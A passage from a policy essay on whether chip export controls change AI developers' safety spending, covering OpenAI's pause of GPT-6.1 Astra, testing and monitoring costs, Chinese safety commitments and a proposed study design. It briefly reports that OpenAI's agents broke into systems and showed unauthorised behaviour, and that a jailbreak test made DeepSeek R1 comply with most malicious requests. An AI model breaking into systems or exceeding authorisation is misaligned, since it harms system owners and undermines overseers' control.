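*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI accepted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow the release of models.

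These pauses contradict the claim that a developer in a race can never risk stopping. Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days before the first pause, and American chip sales to China were rising that autumn. If fear of Chinese competition had dominated OpenAI's decisions, the company would probably not have paused.

The pauses do not rule out an effect from rivalry, because OpenAI might have paused for longer without it. They were also short. Two weeks is about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, but nearly half of a one-month lead over an American one. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since it could hardly train models safely on systems that its own agents had broken into.

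Some of the computing power moved to other work. In the week after 7 August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other classes rose by 17.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra-class models had 23 per cent of the processors beforehand, the total number in use stayed the same, and if they had more, it fell.

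Anthropic slowed down too, postponing its next model's training and moving staff to safety work. Each company loses less by waiting when its main competitor is also waiting. Neither company had any assurance that Chinese developers would slow down, which again suggests that domestic rivals matter most.

The pauses are weak evidence about decoupling. No change in chip controls at the time could explain them, and the companies' stated reasons would have applied even if China had no AI industry.

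### How much safety costs

Competition would give developers a strong reason to neglect safety work if it were very expensive, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that testing costs little compared with training. He puts annual spending at about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work and assumes that training a model such as GPT-6 costs $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would then add about 0.03% to 0.1% to the cost of training.

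That calculation leaves out most of the cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay matter more than the tests themselves, and they suggested a total of about 1 per cent of training costs, or $250 million to $750 million. He doesn't name them or explain how they reached the figure. He expects the next round of safety rules to add perhaps another 1 per cent. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and a cost of 2 per cent would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

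Both estimates cover the kind of testing and disclosure that recent laws require. Containing a model that might attack other computers takes more resources. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring would therefore use 2 per cent of the company's total computing power if those models used a tenth of it, and 10 per cent if they used half.

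Delay can be even more expensive. If a company owns $50 billion worth of chips that last five years, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $385 million, or 15 times Alexander's testing budget. The company can avoid much of this loss by giving the chips other work, as OpenAI did, but it would still lose time to a competitor.

If decoupling widened the American lead over China, it would do little to help American companies pay for safety tests, which they can already afford. It could reduce the competitive disadvantage of delay, but mainly for a company whose closest rival is Chinese.

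### Chinese developers and the chip shortage

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments written by a Chinese industry association, one of which was to test models for risks.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, and reported that none had crossed a red line.

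All this happened after the first broad chip controls, so the shortage did not stop Chinese organisations from working on safety. But they might have done more without it, and a company can sign a safety commitment without spending much on safety.

Outside tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking method in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. These results do not show how much DeepSeek had spent on safeguards or why it had not spent more.

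The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their policies and conduct as well as their models. In July 2025 it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu each an F. In December both received a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+. Companies score higher on the index if they publish safety policies. This is less common in China, where companies also face more direct regulation.

xAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook, received a D in December as well. Neither was cut off from Nvidia's chips. A company can therefore score badly for reasons that have nothing to do with a chip shortage, such as its priorities or how much it chooses to publish.

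A chip shortage could still plausibly reduce safety work. Some tests cost about the same however large the model is. A $25 million testing programme adds 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 5 per cent to the cost of a $500 million one. A smaller company that is short of chips may also have to choose between testing a finished model and training the next one.

A chip shortage could instead leave developers more time for testing. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases in November 2026 because it lacked advanced chips, and its safety staff could have used the delay to study the finished models, but nobody has reported whether they did. There is no direct evidence that a chip shortage led any Chinese developer to cut or increase its safety work.

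### What experts think about competitive pressure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

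The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest of any risk. On average, they thought there was a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 7 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. However, when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

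The survey's definition combines competition between companies with competition between states, which is the main problem with using it to study decoupling. An expert who feared only the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could have given the same answer as one who feared only China. Many of the experts are also co-authors, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and others who have written about AI races, so the survey is not fully independent of that literature. It is weak evidence that competition reduces safety investment, and it provides no evidence on whether chip controls do.

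### Other reasons for safety work to change

If American developers tested their models less after a new chip control, the cause might be competition at home, since another American company can shorten a developer's lead in a day by releasing a new model.

Competition among the companies that buy AI can also encourage developers to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses an economic model in which a developer sells access to its AI to companies that bear some of the cost when it proves unsafe. These companies will pay more for safer AI, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the companies generally increases that investment. The model assumes that they are all alike, and it does not cover competition among developers.

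Regulation is another possible cause. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A developer that published more safety information later that year might have been responding to these rules. Chinese companies face different rules, so comparing American with Chinese developers would mix the effects of regulation with those of chip controls.

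More capable models also need more safety work. OpenAI tightened its security in August because of what Astra might be able to do, and a weaker model would not have required the same precautions. If a chip control made a Chinese developer's models less capable, they might need fewer tests. A researcher who only counted tests could then wrongly conclude that the control had made the company careless.

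Accidents can also have large effects on safety investment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its new measures were part of a wider tightening of its standards and not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack. Even so, a comparison of American safety work in June and December 2026 would mostly measure the effects of that summer's incidents.

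### How researchers could measure the effect

A study could compare companies affected by a technology control with similar unaffected companies, before and after the control took effect. Abiri cites work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that examined thirty firms and found no harm to innovation from American semiconductor controls. Researchers could ask the same question about safety, although companies publish much less about it than about research spending.

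The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a promising test of whether decoupling changes developers' safety investment. It should affect Chinese developers that rented large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad more than those that owned their chips or used Huawei's. Researchers could record how many days each company spent testing a model before release. The numbers below are invented.

| Average days of testing | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
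|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that rented chips abroad | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Other Chinese companies | 36 | 31 | −5 |

Testing fell by five days even at companies that the rule barely affected, perhaps because competition within China had increased. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between this change and the change at the more affected companies, a reduction of seven days. This estimate is valid only if testing would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. Researchers could check whether it had changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years.

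A better study would record the number of safety staff, the computing power they used and the number of outside evaluators as well as the length of the testing period, because a company might spend that period waiting for chips without testing anything. It would also have independent testers try to get round each model's safeguards and compare models of similar capability.

The small number of developers is a serious limitation. With three companies in each group, there are only 20 ways to choose which three are affected, so the affected companies would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the three largest falls in testing by luck. With six companies in each group, the equivalent chance would be 1 in 924, but China may not have 12 comparable frontier developers. Releasing more models would not fully solve the problem, since models from one company reflect the same management and budget.

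The companies also influence each other, which could distort the comparison. If the rule slowed Zhipu, DeepSeek might feel less pressure and test for longer, or it might hurry to take Zhipu's customers.

American developers are harder to study because a control on China changes the competition that all of them face. Researchers could compare developers that earn much of their revenue from work that cheap Chinese models can also do with developers that earn little from it. They could also study the decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, which loosened the controls. If tighter controls lead American companies to test for longer, this decision should have led them to test less. Evidence that testing increased when controls tightened and decreased when they loosened would be much more convincing than evidence of only one of these effects.

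Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and Williams and Freund suggest that it also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. If several developers published figures on safety staffing and investment in the same form, researchers could compare them without relying on leaks or press statements.

Results will take time because the rule's 90-day grace period may let some developers keep their rented chips until mid-February 2027. Researchers who want to know how those companies tested their models before the rule took full effect should collect the information before then.
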